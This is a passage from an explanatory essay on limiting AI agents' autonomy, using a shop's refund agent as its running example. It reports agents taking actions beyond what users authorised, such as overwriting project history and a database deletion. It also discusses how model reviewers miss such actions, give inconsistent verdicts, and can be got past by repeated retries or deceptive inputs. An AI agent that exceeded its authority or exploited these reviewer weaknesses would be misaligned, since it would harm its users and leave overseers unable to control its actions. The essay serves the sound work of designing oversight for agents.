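Each model attempted each task only once, and the test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Between generations, Claude models improved by 13 percentage points at holding back and Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back. Greater caution is worth having because it lowers the error rate in the loss model, but the shop can't treat it as a limit.

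### Reviewers that are also models

A second model can review the agent's actions without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, and it can judge matters that are hard to express as rules. Anthropic added such a reviewer to Claude Code in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead it to approve a harmful action.

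The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

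OpenAI's reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of artificial examples in which the agent did too much. Trębacz and colleagues found that some inputs could mislead the reviewer, and don't expect such systems to become "a source of deterministic guarantees".

A reviewer's verdict can also vary between runs. Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* how Cursor, which made the coding agent involved in the PocketOS deletion, built its reviewer. They looked for "flapping", where the reviewer might allow an action in six runs out of ten and block it in the other four. They took flapping as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear, and rewrote those instructions.

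Inconsistent verdicts on the same action matter more if the agent can try again. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of approval, an agent that can try three times will get the action through about 94% of the time. Claude Code's reviewer passes control to a person after three refusals in a row, but in this example the action would usually be approved before then. The shop's software could instead record that it had refused a refund on order A173 and refuse every later attempt.

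Model reviewers are most useful inside enforced limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer replaces the person who approves requests but doesn't give the agent any new permissions. For users who want deterministic behaviour, Cursor also offers a mode with no model reviewer, in which only actions on a fixed list run without asking.

A reviewer that missed 17% of the shop's wrong refunds would still cut them from 30 a day to about five, which is worthwhile when each costs at most $40. But the same miss rate would let through about one in six attempts to delete the customer database, which would be unacceptable.

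### What governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for explicit limits on what agents may do autonomously and for ways to halt them.

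Singapore's framework is more permissive. IMDA lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions that may require approval. But it describes systems in which a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, and it accepts that some risk will remain. If the approval system fails or the supervisor can't be reached, IMDA suggests refusing the action by default.

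Both documents offer non-binding advice. Read strictly, the Australian guidance might rule out letting the shop's agent handle refunds at all, because refunds involve customers' personal data. Under Singapore's framework, the shop could reasonably let the agent issue $40 refunds on its own and send larger ones to an employee.

### Employees are unpredictable too

Shops let employees issue refunds even though no shop can prove that a new employee will never refund the wrong customer. Rejecting an agent merely because nobody can guarantee its behaviour would be inconsistent.

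However, companies enforce limits even on employees they trust to spend money. They set spending limits, require a second signature for large payments and have one person place orders and another pay for them. The comparison with employees therefore supports giving an agent at least the same limits.

There are also reasons to make an agent's limits tighter than an employee's. Unlike an employee, an agent can't face dismissal or prosecution. A fraudster who finds wording that deceives one copy of an agent can use it on all the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that carries out an action for someone who lacks permission to do it themselves. One defence is IMDA's rule of thumb that a user should never be able to give an agent more authority than the user has.

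Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually earn the same permissions as employees, but write, "We do not live in that future today." This view seems too cautious for small refunds. If random samples show that the agent makes no more mistakes than the staff, and it cannot exceed its cap, the shop has little reason to give it less authority than them over a $40 refund. But few shops would let any employee transfer unlimited sums alone, however good their record.

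### What the limits cost

Tight limits can remove much of an agent's value. A shop would save little by using an agent if an employee had to approve every lookup and refund. Excessive limits can also make a system less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users respond to constant interruptions by switching to a mode with no enforced restrictions.

Well-chosen limits interfere much less. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the agent couldn't leave without permission. The model reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of conversations under Cursor's reviewer include at least one interruption, whereas some of Cursor's business customers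 previously had about 40% of actions blocked. These figures come from companies describing their own products, and they concern programming, where most mistakes are easy to reverse.

IMDA gives the example, from outside programming, of Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems. The company still retired its old ticketing system and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

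A limit barely reduces an agent's usefulness if no legitimate action would break it. The shop's cap on refunds blocks nothing useful, because the shop never has a good reason to refund more than an order's price. Safeguards reduce the agent's usefulness much more when the irreversible action is the whole purpose of the job. If the shop used an agent to pay suppliers by instant transfer and required approval for every payment, the agent would save only the time that employees now spend preparing the payments.
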